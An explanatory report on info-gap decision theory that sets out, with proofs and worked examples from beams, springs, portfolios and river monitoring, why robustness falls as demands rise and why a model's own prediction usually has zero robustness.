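# Zeroing and trade-off theorems for info-gap robustness

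## What does info-gap robustness measure?

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options using a model that may be wrong by an unknown amount. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, developed it. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the disparity between what a decision maker knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. The theory's main quantity is robustness, which is how large an error in the model an option can tolerate and still give a result that the decision maker has set as good enough.

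Ben-Haim's case against optimizing on a best model relies on two theorems about info-gap robustness. By the trade-off theorem, an option's robustness falls or stays the same as the decision maker demands more of it. By the zeroing theorem, an option has zero robustness when the decision maker demands exactly what the model predicts for it, provided that even a tiny error in the model could make the result worse. This holds for every option, including the one the model ranks first.

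### Origins in mechanical reliability

Info-gap theory began in engineering. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* traces it from the assay of material, through mechanical systems, to a theory of mechanical reliability, which Ben-Haim published in 1996 as *Robust Reliability in the Mechanical Sciences*. Reliability engineers had traditionally asked how probable it was that a system would accomplish its mission. But Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* attributes much of the uncertainty in a mechanical system to unfamiliar environments, new materials or new uses of old technology. An engineer can write down a probability distribution for these, but it may be hard to verify. Ben-Haim instead asked how wrong the models and data could be before the design stopped meeting its specifications.

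That question applies to more than machines. Ben-Haim published axioms for the uncertainty models in 1999 and a general decision theory in *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001; second edition 2006). Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* lists project management, biological conservation, medical decisions, economics and homeland security among the fields where researchers have since applied the theory.

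### The parts of an analysis

Every info-gap analysis needs a model of the system, a performance requirement and a model of the uncertainty.

The system model is a reward function R(q,u). The option q might be the thickness of a beam, a portfolio of shares, or "go" or "no-go". The decision maker is unsure about u, which can be a number, a function or a probability distribution whose shape is in doubt. The decision maker's best guess of u is the estimate ũ, so the predicted reward is R(q,ũ). The option with the highest predicted reward is the nominal optimum.

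The performance requirement is a demand r, the reward that the decision maker requires. (Ben-Haim calls it the critical reward.)

The unusual part is the info-gap model of uncertainty, a family of sets U(h), one for each number h ≥ 0. Each set contains the values of u that the decision maker allows for when the estimate may be off by as much as h, which is called the horizon of uncertainty. Ben-Haim's example in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty* (2017) is toxic waste that an industrial plant releases into a river. Chemical reactions and adsorption remove the waste at a rate that depends on time, temperature, concentration and much else. Scientists have a best model of the removal rate, but they know too little to say how probable any given departure from it is. So U(h) contains every removal-rate function that stays within a fraction h of the best model. At h = 0.2, it contains every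 function within 20% of the best model at every place and time.

Such families obey two axioms:

- **Contraction:** U(0) = {ũ}. With no allowance for error, the estimate is the only possibility.
- **Nesting:** if h < h′, then U(h) ⊆ U(h′). A larger allowance keeps every possibility that a smaller one admitted and may add more.

h measures uncertainty only because of nesting; without it, a larger h could rule out possibilities that a smaller h allowed. Ben-Haim's lecture notes present contraction as a property of all info-gap models, whereas *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) calls it common but not universal, since a decision maker may have no specific estimate. This difference doesn't affect the trade-off theorem, which needs only nesting, but it does affect the zeroing theorem, which is about a prediction and therefore needs an estimate.

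### No known bound and no probabilities

At a given h, the decision maker does not know which member of U(h) is the true u. The decision maker also does not know how large h must be for U(h) to contain the true u.

The second layer is why h has no known upper bound. An engineer who knew that a load could never differ from its estimate by more than 20% could design for a 20% overload. Info-gap models are for cases where nobody knows that figure, so the sets keep growing as h increases and the analysis never assumes a worst case. Some quantities are limited by definition. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so sets of probabilities stop growing once they fill that range. In Technion's account, this limit is harmless because it comes from the mathematics of probability and gives the decision maker no information about the event.

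Info-gap robustness puts no probabilities on u or h. The obvious way to assign them in ignorance is to treat all values as equally likely, but the probabilities then depend on which quantity we choose to describe. Ben-Haim shows this with an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Suppose we know only that a substance's density lies between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre. If all densities in that range are equally likely, the density has a 3/4 chance of lying between 1.5 and 3. But we could equally well describe the substance by its specific volume, the reciprocal of density, which lies between 1/3 and 1. A density between 1.5 and 3 corresponds to a specific volume between 1/3 and 2/3, and if all specific volumes are equally likely, the chance of that is 1/2 instead of 3/4.

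Ben-Haim concludes that ignorance is not probabilistic. The example supports the weaker claim that an even spread is not a neutral way to express ignorance, because it depends on the choice of scale. Someone who has a reason to prefer a particular distribution avoids the contradiction. Ben-Haim also argues, more practically, that analysts usually estimate the frequency of rare events from a distribution fitted mostly to ordinary ones. If they choose the wrong type of distribution, they can badly misjudge how often the rare events happen, and those are often the catastrophes the decision maker cares about most.

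Because an info-gap model does not use probabilities, it gives no information about whether the true u is likely to be near the estimate. Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, has made this point for years.

### From guaranteed reward to robustness

Take one option and one horizon of uncertainty h. Among all the values of u in U(h), find the one that is worst for this option. The reward there is the option's guaranteed reward:

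m(h) = min R(q,u) over all u in U(h)

If the true u lies in U(h), the option yields at least m(h). At h = 0, the guaranteed reward equals the predicted reward, by contraction.

The robustness of the option at demand r is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which the guaranteed reward still meets the demand:

ĥ(q,r) = max { h : m(h) ≥ r }

Strictly, the robustness is the least upper bound of the values of h that satisfy the condition. If no h satisfies it, Ben-Haim sets the robustness to zero. When R measures a cost, the minimum becomes a maximum and the demand becomes an upper limit. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, describes the same quantity geometrically as the size of the largest neighbourhood around the estimate in which the option meets the demand everywhere.

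In simple cases, an option's robustness can be found by setting its guaranteed reward m(h) equal to the demand r and solving for h. If the solution is negative, the robustness is zero. The option's robustness curve, which plots robustness against the demand, is therefore the plot of its guaranteed reward with the axes swapped.

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, works this through for a beam that rests on a support at each end. The estimated load is the same all along the beam, φ̃ newtons per metre, and at horizon h the true load may differ from it by up to h at any point. The beam fails if the bending moment exceeds a critical value M. This is a cost, so the thing to find is the largest moment at horizon h. It occurs at the middle of the beam when the load is as heavy as U(h) allows along the whole length L, and it equals (φ̃ + h)L²/8. Setting that equal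 to M and solving gives

ĥ = 8M/L² − φ̃

For example, a 4-metre beam might have an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre and a critical moment of 3,000 newton-metres. The predicted moment is 2,000 newton-metres, so the beam is safe if the estimate is correct. Its robustness is 500 newtons per metre, so the load can be 50% above the estimate before failure becomes possible.

### Two options, A and B

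The rest of this report uses an example with two options. Option A has a predicted reward of 10, and its guaranteed reward falls by 4 for each unit of h. Option B has a predicted reward of 8, but its guaranteed reward falls by 1 per unit. These rates are the options' sensitivities.

For a concrete case, let u be a single number with estimate 0, and let U(h) be the interval from −h to h. If A yields 10 + 4u and B yields 8 + u, then the worst u for both options is −h. The guaranteed rewards are 10 − 4h for A and 8 − h for B. Setting each equal to r and solving for h gives

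ĥ(A,r) = (10 − r)/4 and ĥ(B,r) = 8 − r

or zero where these are negative.

| Demand r | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Robustness never rises going down either column, and each option's robustness reaches zero at its predicted reward, which is 10 for A and 8 for B. B is more robust at demands of 6 and 7, and A is more robust at 8 and 9.

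The zeros in B's column have two causes. At a demand of 8, B meets the demand if the estimate is exactly right, but falls short with even the smallest unfavourable error. At 9 or 10, B falls short even if the estimate is right, so no h satisfies the condition and the zero is a convention. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, explains the convention by saying that no value of u could then deliver the demanded reward. That is too strong, because B would yield 9 if u were 1. A zero means that the option is not guaranteed to meet the demand if the estimate is wrong, though it may still do so by luck.

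Straight-line robustness curves like these also occur in less artificial problems. In Ben-Haim's model of portfolio investment, the guaranteed return is the predicted return minus h times a sensitivity that depends on the portfolio. The robustness is again the difference between the predicted return and the demand, divided by this sensitivity. Ben-Haim compares two sets of investments, one with a better predicted return and the other with less uncertainty about its returns, and they behave just as A and B do.

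Robustness is measured in the units of h, which are newtons per metre for the beam and a fraction of the estimate for the river, so whether a robustness of 2 is large or small depends on how the sets U(h) grow. Robustness is also not a probability. A robustness of 1 for B at a demand of 7 means that B yields at least 7 if u is within 1 of its estimate, but it doesn't tell us how likely u is to be that close. Ben-Haim accepts that the more robust of two options need not be the more likely to succeed, and proves conditions under which it is. In the example of A and B above, the more robust option is at least as likely to succeed because the same u moves both rewards in the same direction. A yields at least 7 whenever u ≥ −0.75 and B whenever u ≥ −1, so B is at least as likely as A to meet that demand whatever the distribution of u. This argument would fail if each reward depended on a separate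 unknown.

### Satisficing and robust satisficing

Ben-Haim's answer to how a decision maker should use such a table starts from an idea of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* took issue with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows a great deal about the available options and has the computational skill to find the best one. Real people lack both the knowledge and the skill, and Simon held that they mostly satisfice, which means they settle for an option that is good enough. An option is good enough if it reaches the person's aspiration level, which Simon defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted in Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the paper). The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* gives the example of a shopper who sets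 an aspiration level, looks at possible purchases one at a time, and buys the first that reaches it.

Ben-Haim's demand r corresponds to Simon's aspiration level, but the two are needed for different reasons. Simon's shopper stops early because no one can examine every option. Choosing between A and B requires no search, and A clearly has the higher predicted reward. A demand is needed here because that prediction may be wrong.

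Satisficing alone often leaves several acceptable options. At a demand of 7, A and B both have high enough predicted rewards, and Simon's shopper would take whichever came up first. Ben-Haim proposes using this freedom of choice to protect against surprise. Robust satisficing means setting an adequate demand and then choosing the option with the greatest robustness at that demand. It maximizes the error that the choice can withstand, while the reward only has to be adequate. It selects B at a demand of 7, although A is the nominal optimum, and A at a demand of 9.

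The choice depends on the demand, which comes from outside the calculation. A decision maker cannot use the table to determine whether 7 is enough. Ben-Haim says that the theory does not single out one rational decision, and describes the robustness function as a support tool for exploring options. Ben-Haim adds that in practice people often settle on the demand and the option together, going back and forth between them as they look at the curves.

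## Why does robustness fall as the demand rises?

Option A yields at least 8 as long as the error in the estimate is no larger than 0.5. A reward of at least 8 is also a reward of at least 7, so A meets a demand of 7 for all the same errors. It also meets it for some larger errors, up to 0.75. The trade-off theorem generalizes this. For any option q and any two demands r < r′,

ĥ(q,r′) ≤ ĥ(q,r)

To prove it, take any horizon h at which q guarantees the higher demand r′, so that m(h) ≥ r′. Since r′ > r, q also guarantees the lower demand r at that horizon. The horizons at which q guarantees r therefore include all those at which it guarantees r′. Robustness is the least upper bound of these horizons, and adding members to a set cannot lower its least upper bound, so robustness at r is at least as great as at r′. If no horizon guarantees r′, robustness at r′ is zero by convention, and the result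 still holds because robustness is never negative.

The inequality follows from the definition of robustness alone, although Ben-Haim calls the theorem an immediate consequence of nesting. Nesting is needed to interpret robustness as the amount of error an option tolerates. Because each larger set contains the smaller ones, the guaranteed reward cannot rise as h grows, so an option that meets a demand at one horizon also meets it at every smaller horizon. Without nesting, an option might meet a demand at h = 2 but miss it at h = 1, and a robustness of 2 would not mean that the option tolerates every error up to 2.

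The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the reward function, and it also works for other ways of making the demand stricter. Suppose that a beam must carry its load and also sag by less than a centimetre. If the beam is guaranteed to meet both requirements up to some horizon of uncertainty, it is guaranteed to meet the first up to that horizon, so adding the second cannot raise its robustness. *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness* (Ben-Haim, 2026) describes a related trade-off in intelligence analysis, where more informative assertions are less reliable under a condition on how informativeness scales. A commander learns more from a forecast that an attack will come on Tuesday than from one that it will come this week, but the Tuesday forecast is easier to get wrong.

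Ben-Haim's lecture notes say the result is sometimes called the pessimist's theorem and ask students to work out why. Ben-Haim and Cogan give an answer in the volume *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification*, where they say that the trade-off quantifies a healthy pessimist's intuition that ambitious requirements are more vulnerable to surprise than modest ones.

### When the fall is strict

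Robustness can stay the same when the demand rises, and the proof above doesn't rule this out. Ben-Haim's 2011 paper allows for it by using the weak inequality. In 2001 he had written that robustness "decreases monotonically" as the required reward rises, citing a paper from the previous year for the proof. That wording is easily misread as saying that every increase in the demand lowers robustness.

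The guaranteed reward can stay the same as h grows. One option for which it does pays 10 while |u| is below 1 and 4 otherwise, like a contract with a fixed penalty for missing a tolerance. The estimate is 0, and U(h) is again the interval from −h to h. At any h below 1, the option pays 10 for every u in the interval, so the guaranteed reward is 10. At h = 1 the interval includes u = 1, and the guaranteed reward drops to 4 and stays there.

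Now suppose that the decision maker demands 5. The option guarantees this at every h below 1 and at no h from 1 upwards, so its robustness is 1. The robustness is also 1 for every other demand above 4 and up to 10, so raising the demand from 5 to 10 does not lower it. The predicted reward is 10, and a tiny error cannot make the result worse, so this option is an exception to the zeroing theorem too. The example also shows why the definition needs a least upper bound, since there is no largest number below 1.

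The flat stretch comes from the jump in the guaranteed reward. If the guaranteed reward changes continuously with h, robustness falls strictly as the demand rises, over demands that are no higher than the predicted reward and have finite robustness. If r′ is such a demand and h′ is its robustness, the guaranteed reward at h′ must be exactly r′. If it were higher, it would still be above r′ at slightly larger horizons, and the robustness would be more than h′. If it were lower, it would already be below r′ at slightly smaller horizons, and the robustness would be less than h′. For any lower demand r, the guaranteed reward at h′ is above r and, by continuity, stays above r slightly beyond h′. The robustness at r is therefore greater than h′.

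In the contract example, continuity fails because the reward jumps, although the sets U(h) grow smoothly. It can also fail when the reward is smooth but the sets jump. Suppose an analyst of option A allows for an additional source of error only once h reaches 1, so that U(h) runs from −h to h when h < 1 and from −(h + 1) to h + 1 when h ≥ 1. A's guaranteed reward approaches 6 as h approaches 1, then drops to 2 at h = 1, so A's robustness is 1 for every demand from 2 to 6.

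Conversely, robustness jumps where the guaranteed reward is level over a range of horizons. The contract pays at least 4 whatever the error, so its robustness is unlimited at a demand of 4 but only 1 at a demand of 4.01. This pairing of jumps with flat stretches occurs generally in functions that only rise or only fall. *Please, not another note about Generalized Inverses* (2023) proves this and corrects errors of detail in several earlier papers.

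Even with a continuous guaranteed reward, robustness stops falling once it reaches zero, as B's does at a demand of 8.

### The price of robustness

The robustness curve is the graph of the guaranteed reward, m(h), with the axes swapped. Where m(h) falls continuously and is never level, the curve is the inverse of m(h), and its slope is the reciprocal of the slope of m(h).

That slope determines how much the demand must fall to gain one unit of robustness. A's guaranteed reward falls by 4 for each unit of h, so someone who wants one more unit of robustness from A must lower the demand by 4. For B, the reduction is 1. In both cases, it equals the option's sensitivity. On a graph with robustness on the vertical axis, a steep curve means that a small reduction in the demand adds a lot of robustness.

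Equal reductions in the demand can add different amounts of robustness. Ben-Haim and Cogan consider a force that pushes against something elastic, such as a spring, whose stiffness is uncertain. The displacement is the force divided by the stiffness, and it must reach a required value r. With their numbers, the guaranteed displacement is 3/(1 + h), which makes the robustness 3/r − 1. Lowering the demand from the predicted displacement of 3 to 2 adds 0.5 to the robustness, and lowering it from 2 to 1 adds another 1.5. A decision maker who starts from the prediction must therefore lower the demand more for the first unit of robustness than for later ones.

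Sometimes a designer can choose the price. In an example from Ben-Haim's lecture notes, a town will release waste into a river, and N evenly spaced instruments measure the density of biomass along a stretch of length L. An alarm sounds if any reading exceeds a threshold ρ₀. The danger is that all the readings are acceptable while the biomass between the instruments is not. The density is thought to change along the river at a rate of at most s̃, and at horizon h it may change at up to (1 + h)s̃. The most biomass that could go undetected is then

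Lρ₀ + (1 + h)L²s̃/(4(N − 1))

The town requires the biomass to stay below a critical amount. To gain one unit of robustness, it must raise that amount by L²s̃/(4(N − 1)). Going from five instruments to nine doubles the number of gaps between them, which halves the increase needed.

Knowing how much robustness they lose by demanding more can also help people decide what to demand. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three decision methods, describes robustness curves as useful for elicitation (finding out what decision makers want) because they show the trade-off between uncertainty and cost. Ben-Haim's 2001 paper likens choosing a point on the curve to gambling, because the decision maker chooses how much security to give up for reward, even though the analysis contains no probabilities.

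### A formula for small errors

The sensitivity often follows directly from the reward function. Let g be the gradient of the reward at the estimate, which is the list of rates at which the reward changes with each component of u. For a small error v, the reward is approximately R(q,ũ) + g·v. Suppose that U(h) contains every u within a distance h of the estimate. The worst error of size h then lowers the reward by about h‖g‖\*, where ‖g‖\* is the largest value of g·v over all errors v of size 1. Mathematicians call ‖g‖\* the dual norm of g. Setting the guaranteed reward equal to r and solving for h gives

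ĥ(q,r) ≈ (R(q,ũ) − r)/‖g‖\*

The robustness is the margin between the prediction and the demand, divided by the sensitivity.

The dual norm depends on how the analyst measures the size of an error. Suppose the reward changes by 3 for each unit of one component and by 4 for each unit of another. If each component can be wrong by up to h independently, both errors can be at their worst together, and the sensitivity is 3 + 4 = 7. If the analyst instead limits the straight-line distance from the estimate to h, a larger error in one component leaves less room for error in the other, and the sensitivity is √(3² + 4²) = 5. An option with a margin of 35 has a robustness of 5 under the first measure and 7 under the second.

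The formula is exact for a reward that is linear in u, provided that the demand is no higher than the prediction. For other rewards it is reliable only when the demand is close to the prediction. In the spring example, the formula gives a robustness of (3 − r)/3. At a demand of 2.7 this is 0.10, compared with an exact robustness of 0.11, but at a demand of 1 it is 0.67, compared with an exact robustness of 2.

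The formula fails if the gradient is zero. For example, an option that yields 10 − u² has its highest reward at the estimate, u = 0, so a small error barely lowers the reward. Its robustness is √(10 − r), which still falls as the demand r rises, but lowering the demand by only 0.01, from 10 to 9.99, raises robustness from 0 to 0.1.

The unknown u can also be a whole function. *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024) studies a cantilever, a beam clamped at one end, as a simple model of a radio tower or an aircraft wing. The load varies uncertainly over time, and U(h) contains every load history whose squared departures from the estimate add up to at most h². The deflection at any moment is a weighted sum of the earlier loads. The robustness is the permitted deflection minus the size of the predicted deflection, all divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights.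 This is the formula above, applied to a quantity that should be small instead of a reward that should be large.

Both the prediction and the sensitivity depend on the design. In Ben-Haim's numerical example, a stiffer beam gives better protection than damping while the expected load lasts, but worse protection afterwards.

### A loaded beam

The beam on two supports is another case in which the demand is a limit on a cost. The heaviest load is the worst one because load at any point adds to the bending moment all along the beam. A uniform load w produces a moment of wx(L − x)/2 at a distance x from one end, which is greatest in the middle. That is the reasoning behind the beam's robustness at a permitted moment M:

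ĥ = 8M/L² − φ̃

For a beam 2 metres long with an estimated load of 10 newtons per metre, the robustness is 2M − 10, where M is the permitted moment in newton-metres. It rises with M because a larger permitted moment is a less strict demand. Tightening the limit from 6 newton-metres to 5 reduces the robustness from 2 newtons per metre to 0.

Each extra newton per metre of robustness requires the permitted moment to rise by L²/8, which is half a newton-metre here. A beam twice as long would need four times that increase. The increase also depends on what the engineer knows about the load. If the estimated load and its possible error both follow half a sine wave, greatest in the middle and zero at the ends, the increase is L²/π², or about 0.41 newton-metres for the 2-metre beam, with h now measuring the error at the middle.

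### A portfolio of two assets

An investor puts qᵢ dollars into asset i, which returns uᵢ for each dollar. The total return is qᵀu, the sum of the products qᵢuᵢ, and the predicted total is qᵀũ. Ben-Haim's set for each h contains every u = ũ + v for which vᵀWv ≤ h², where W is the inverse of the covariance matrix of past returns. These sets are ellipsoids that extend furthest in the directions where returns have varied most.

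To find the guaranteed return, rescale the errors by writing w = W^(1/2)v. The condition on v then becomes that w is no longer than h, and the change in the total return is (W^(−1/2)q)ᵀw. This is lowest when w has length h and points in the opposite direction to W^(−1/2)q, which gives a loss of h√(qᵀW⁻¹q). The guaranteed return is therefore qᵀũ − h√(qᵀW⁻¹q), and setting it equal to r gives

ĥ(q,r) = (qᵀũ − r)/√(qᵀW⁻¹q)

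or zero if this is negative. Since W⁻¹ is the covariance matrix, the sensitivity is the standard deviation that the portfolio's return would have had in the past.

For example, suppose an investor divides $100 between shares, with a predicted return of 10% and a standard deviation of 15%, and bonds, with a predicted return of 6% and a standard deviation of 5%. The two assets' past returns are uncorrelated. With everything in shares, the predicted return is $10 and the sensitivity is 15. With everything in bonds, the predicted return is $6 and the sensitivity is 5. With $20 in shares and $80 in bonds, the predicted return is $2 + $4.80 = $6.80 and the sensitivity is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

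| Demand | All shares | All bonds | $20 shares, $80 bonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| $4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| $6 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.16 |
| $8 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

At a demand of $4, the mixture has a robustness of 0.56. The worst returns at that horizon are 4.96% on shares and 3.76% on bonds. These yield $0.99 and $3.01, which add up to the $4 demanded.

The trade-off theorem applies to each column separately, so it doesn't imply that an option with a higher predicted reward is less robust than one with a lower predicted reward. The mixture has a higher predicted reward than bonds alone and is also more robust at every demand below $6.80. An investor who moves from bonds to the mixture faces the trade-off only when deciding how much to demand of the mixture.

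The most robust split depends on the demand. At $4 it is $25 in shares and $75 in bonds, with a robustness of 0.57. At $5 it is about $36 in shares and $64 in bonds, because bonds leave little margin above that demand. Ben-Haim works out the special case in which all assets have the same predicted return. The most robust split then doesn't depend on the demand, and if past returns are uncorrelated, the amount in each asset is inversely proportional to its variance. With the standard deviations above, that would mean $10 in shares and $90 in bonds.

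Ben-Haim also has a corresponding result for good surprises. The opportuneness of an option is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which a hoped-for windfall becomes possible, and it never falls as the windfall grows. Option A could yield 14 if the estimate were off by 1, whereas B would need an error of 6. Because A is more sensitive to error, the demand on it must be lowered more to gain the same robustness, but a smaller error can also produce a windfall.

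## Why does a model's own prediction have zero robustness, and when does it not?

Robustness reached zero at the prediction in most of the examples so far, including option A, the spring and the portfolios, but not in the contract with a fixed penalty. The zeroing theorem therefore needs a condition that option A meets and the contract does not.

In his lecture notes on robustness, Ben-Haim uses "zeroing" for two facts. The beam in his example has zero robustness when the permitted bending moment equals the predicted one, and also when it is lower. A permitted moment below the prediction corresponds to a demand above the predicted reward, and robustness is then always zero. Exceptions occur only when the demand equals the prediction.

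### Demanding more than the prediction

Suppose the demand r is higher than the predicted reward R(q,ũ). U(0) contains the estimate ũ by contraction, and every larger set contains it by nesting. The guaranteed reward m(h) is the lowest reward over U(h), so it is at most R(q,ũ), which is less than r. No horizon h therefore satisfies m(h) ≥ r, and the robustness is zero by convention.

B is in this position when the demand is 9. The argument requires no assumptions about the reward function. It also has little to do with error, because the option misses the demand even if the model has no error.

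### Demanding exactly the prediction

Now let r equal R(q,ũ). The option meets this demand at h = 0, where the estimate is the only possibility. What matters is whether it also meets the demand at some larger horizon. The exact condition is:

ĥ(q, R(q,ũ)) = 0 if and only if every U(h) with h > 0 contains some u for which R(q,u) < R(q,ũ)

To prove this, suppose that every set U(h) with h > 0 contains a worse u. Then m(h) < R(q,ũ) for every h > 0, so the option guarantees its predicted reward only at h = 0, and its robustness is 0. Conversely, suppose that for some h′ > 0 the set U(h′) contains no worse u. Then the option guarantees its predicted reward at h′, so its robustness is at least h′ > 0.

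A meets the condition because every interval from −h to h contains −h, where A yields 10 − 4h. Even when h is 0.001, A can yield 0.004 less than 10, so it does not guarantee 10.

The theorem makes no exception for the nominal optimum, which is the best choice of q when u equals its estimate. The theorem's condition concerns what happens to a single q when u changes, and the proof doesn't depend on how that q compares with other options.

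*Cascading Failures* (Ben-Haim, 2018) applies zeroing to a predicted probability in the game of telephone. A hundred people pass on a message one after another, and once someone garbles it, it stays garbled. The estimated probability that each person passes it on accurately is 0.999. For no more than 20 of the 100 transmissions to be wrong, the first 80 must all be accurate, which has a probability of 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%. The predicted chance of more than 20 being wrong is therefore about 8%. Requiring the chance to be no higher than this prediction leaves zero robustness, because it would be higher if people were even slightly less accurate than estimated. Accepting a chance of 15% would allow the accuracy to fall to about 0.998.

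### Local minima

For most info-gap models, there is no need to check every set. Suppose that each U(h) with h > 0 contains everything within some distance of ũ, however short. Suppose also that the sets shrink to ũ as h falls to zero, so that for any distance, some U(h) with h > 0 lies entirely within it. Then the robustness at the prediction is zero exactly when ũ is not a local minimum of the reward in u. (The estimate is a local minimum if no u close to it yields less than it does.)

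Suppose that ũ is a local minimum of the reward. Then no u within some distance of ũ yields less than ũ does. Since the sets U(h) shrink toward ũ as h approaches 0, some U(h) with h > 0 lies within that distance. The option guarantees its predicted reward on that set, so the prediction has positive robustness. Now suppose that ũ is not a local minimum. Then there are worse values of u arbitrarily close to ũ, and every U(h) with h > 0 contains at least one of them because it contains everything within some distance of ũ. The prediction therefore has zero robustness.

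When R measures a cost, the robustness at the prediction is zero exactly when ũ is not a local maximum.

This explains why zeroing is so common. If the reward is smooth and its gradient at ũ is not zero, a small step in some direction lowers the reward, so zeroing holds. If the gradient is zero, zeroing still holds when ũ is a local maximum, as for the reward 10 − u², or a point from which the reward rises in some directions and falls in others.

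The two assumptions about the sets usually hold. Ben-Haim's 2001 paper lists further axioms that info-gap models often satisfy, including linear expansion, under which doubling h doubles how far the set extends from the estimate ũ in every direction. Under this axiom, the sets shrink to ũ if U(1) is bounded, and they all contain everything near ũ if U(1) does.

When either assumption fails, we have to use the exact condition. If an analyst knows that u cannot be below its estimate of 0, U(h) runs from 0 to h. A then yields at least 10 for every u in the set, so its robustness at its own prediction is unlimited, even though its reward is lower just below 0. The opposite can happen when the sets don't shrink to the estimate as h approaches 0. Suppose U(h) runs from −(h + 1) to h + 1 for every h > 0. Every such set includes u = 1, where the fixed-penalty contract pays only 4, so the contract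 has zero robustness at a demand of 10 even though its reward has a local minimum at the estimate.

### Exceptions

The table applies the condition to six rewards. In each case the estimate is 0 and U(h) is the interval from −h to h.

| Reward | Predicted reward | Robustness at the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 + 4u | 10 | 0 |
| 10 − u² | 10 | 0 |
| 7, whatever u is | 7 | unlimited |
| 5 + \|u\| | 5 | unlimited |
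| 5 + u² − u⁴ | 5 | 1 |
| 10 if \|u\| < 1, otherwise 4 | 10 | 1 |

The fixed payment of 7 is the simplest exception. No error in u can lower it, so its robustness is unlimited at every demand up to 7 and zero above that. Treating the payment as fixed is a modelling assumption, though. Someone who doubts that the payer will pay should include that doubt in u, and the exception may then disappear.

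The reward 5 + |u| depends on u, but it is lowest at the estimate, u = 0. An investor can get a payoff of roughly this shape by buying both the right to buy a share and the right to sell one at today's price. The payoff grows the further the price moves in either direction, so if the investor estimates that the price won't move, any error raises the payoff.

An estimate can also be the worst case because the uncertain quantity has a limit. In the game of telephone, suppose the estimated accuracy is 0, meaning that everyone garbles the message. The predicted chance of a large failure is then 100%, and no error in the estimate can raise it. If the permitted chance is also 100%, Ben-Haim's formula gives a robustness of zero, because it gives the horizon at which the chance first reaches the permitted level. But by the definition of robustness, the robustness is unlimited, because the chance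 never exceeds that level.

Nobody would permit a 100% chance of failure, but worst-case estimates have practical uses. If a safety officer predicts how long it takes to evacuate a theatre by assuming every seat is full, no error in the audience estimate can make the evacuation slower than predicted. The prediction may still be wrong for other reasons, such as a blocked exit, and it has zero robustness if U(h) includes even slight delays of that kind.

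The reward 5 + u² − u⁴ shows that a local minimum doesn't have to give unlimited robustness. An error of up to 1 in either direction keeps the reward at 5 or above, and a larger one takes it below 5. The contract also has a robustness of 1, but because its reward is level near the estimate instead of rising. Pass marks and rounding also produce level stretches.

### Why the norm does not matter

The size of a robustness value depends on how the analyst measures errors. Whether the robustness at the prediction is zero does not, provided that u is a finite list of numbers and each U(h) contains every u within a distance h of the estimate. The reason is that all norms on such a list agree about what it means to be close to ũ. For any two norms a and b, there are positive constants c and C such that

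c‖v‖ₐ ≤ ‖v‖_b ≤ C‖v‖ₐ for every error v

So if ũ is a local minimum under one norm, meaning that no u within some distance of ũ yields less than ũ does, it is also a local minimum under the other, though the distance may differ.

The table uses the earlier reward, which changes by 3 for each unit of one component and by 4 for each unit of another. It adds a third measure of an error's size, the sum of the sizes of its components.

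| Size of an error | Sensitivity | Robustness with a margin of 35 | Robustness with no margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest component | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Sum of components | 4 | 8.75 | 0 |

Ben-Haim's portfolio formula, (qᵀũ − r)/√(qᵀW⁻¹q), has the same property. The matrix W, which determines the shape of the sets, appears only in the denominator. If the investor with $20 in shares and $80 in bonds doubles the estimates of both standard deviations, the robustness at a demand of $4 halves from 0.56 to 0.28, but the robustness at the predicted return of $6.80 remains zero.

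If u is a function, two functions can be close in one norm and far apart in another, so the choice of norm can matter, though it often doesn't. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Estimation and Forecasting*, analyses an uncertain stress-strain curve twice, first limiting the errors in the coefficients that describe the curve and then limiting the total squared error along it. The performance requirements also differ, but the robustness at the prediction is zero in both analyses.

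The norm does matter, for example, for a contract that pays 10 if the load on a beam differs from its estimate by less than 1 newton per metre at every point, and 4 otherwise. If h limits the error at each point, the contract has a robustness of 1 at a demand of 10. If h² instead limits the total squared error along the beam, the robustness is zero, because an error of 1 newton per metre over a stretch h² metres long has a total squared error of h². Every U(h) with h > 0 therefore contains a load that reduces the payment to 4.

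### When the decision stays the same

Ben-Haim's lecture notes on robustness also define the robustness of a decision rule D, which might select a design or classify a structure as safe or unsafe. It is the largest horizon at which every possible u leads to the same decision as the estimate:

ĥ = max { h : D(u) = D(ũ) for all u in U(h) }

Suppose we choose whichever of A and B yields more. A yields more when 10 + 4u > 8 + u, or u > −2/3. The choice of A therefore has a robustness of 2/3, although A has zero robustness at its own predicted reward.

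For a choice from a short list of options, robustness in this sense is usually positive. We can assign a reward of 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes, which is a step reward like the contract's. The decision's robustness is zero only if the estimate lies on the boundary between two decisions, as it would here if A's predicted reward were 8, the same as B's.

Some decisions vary continuously with the forecast. If a dairy sets its production equal to its sales forecast, for example, any change in the forecast changes the decision, so the decision has zero robustness if it must stay exactly the same. Ben-Haim also gives a looser definition of robustness that allows the decision to change by up to a chosen amount.

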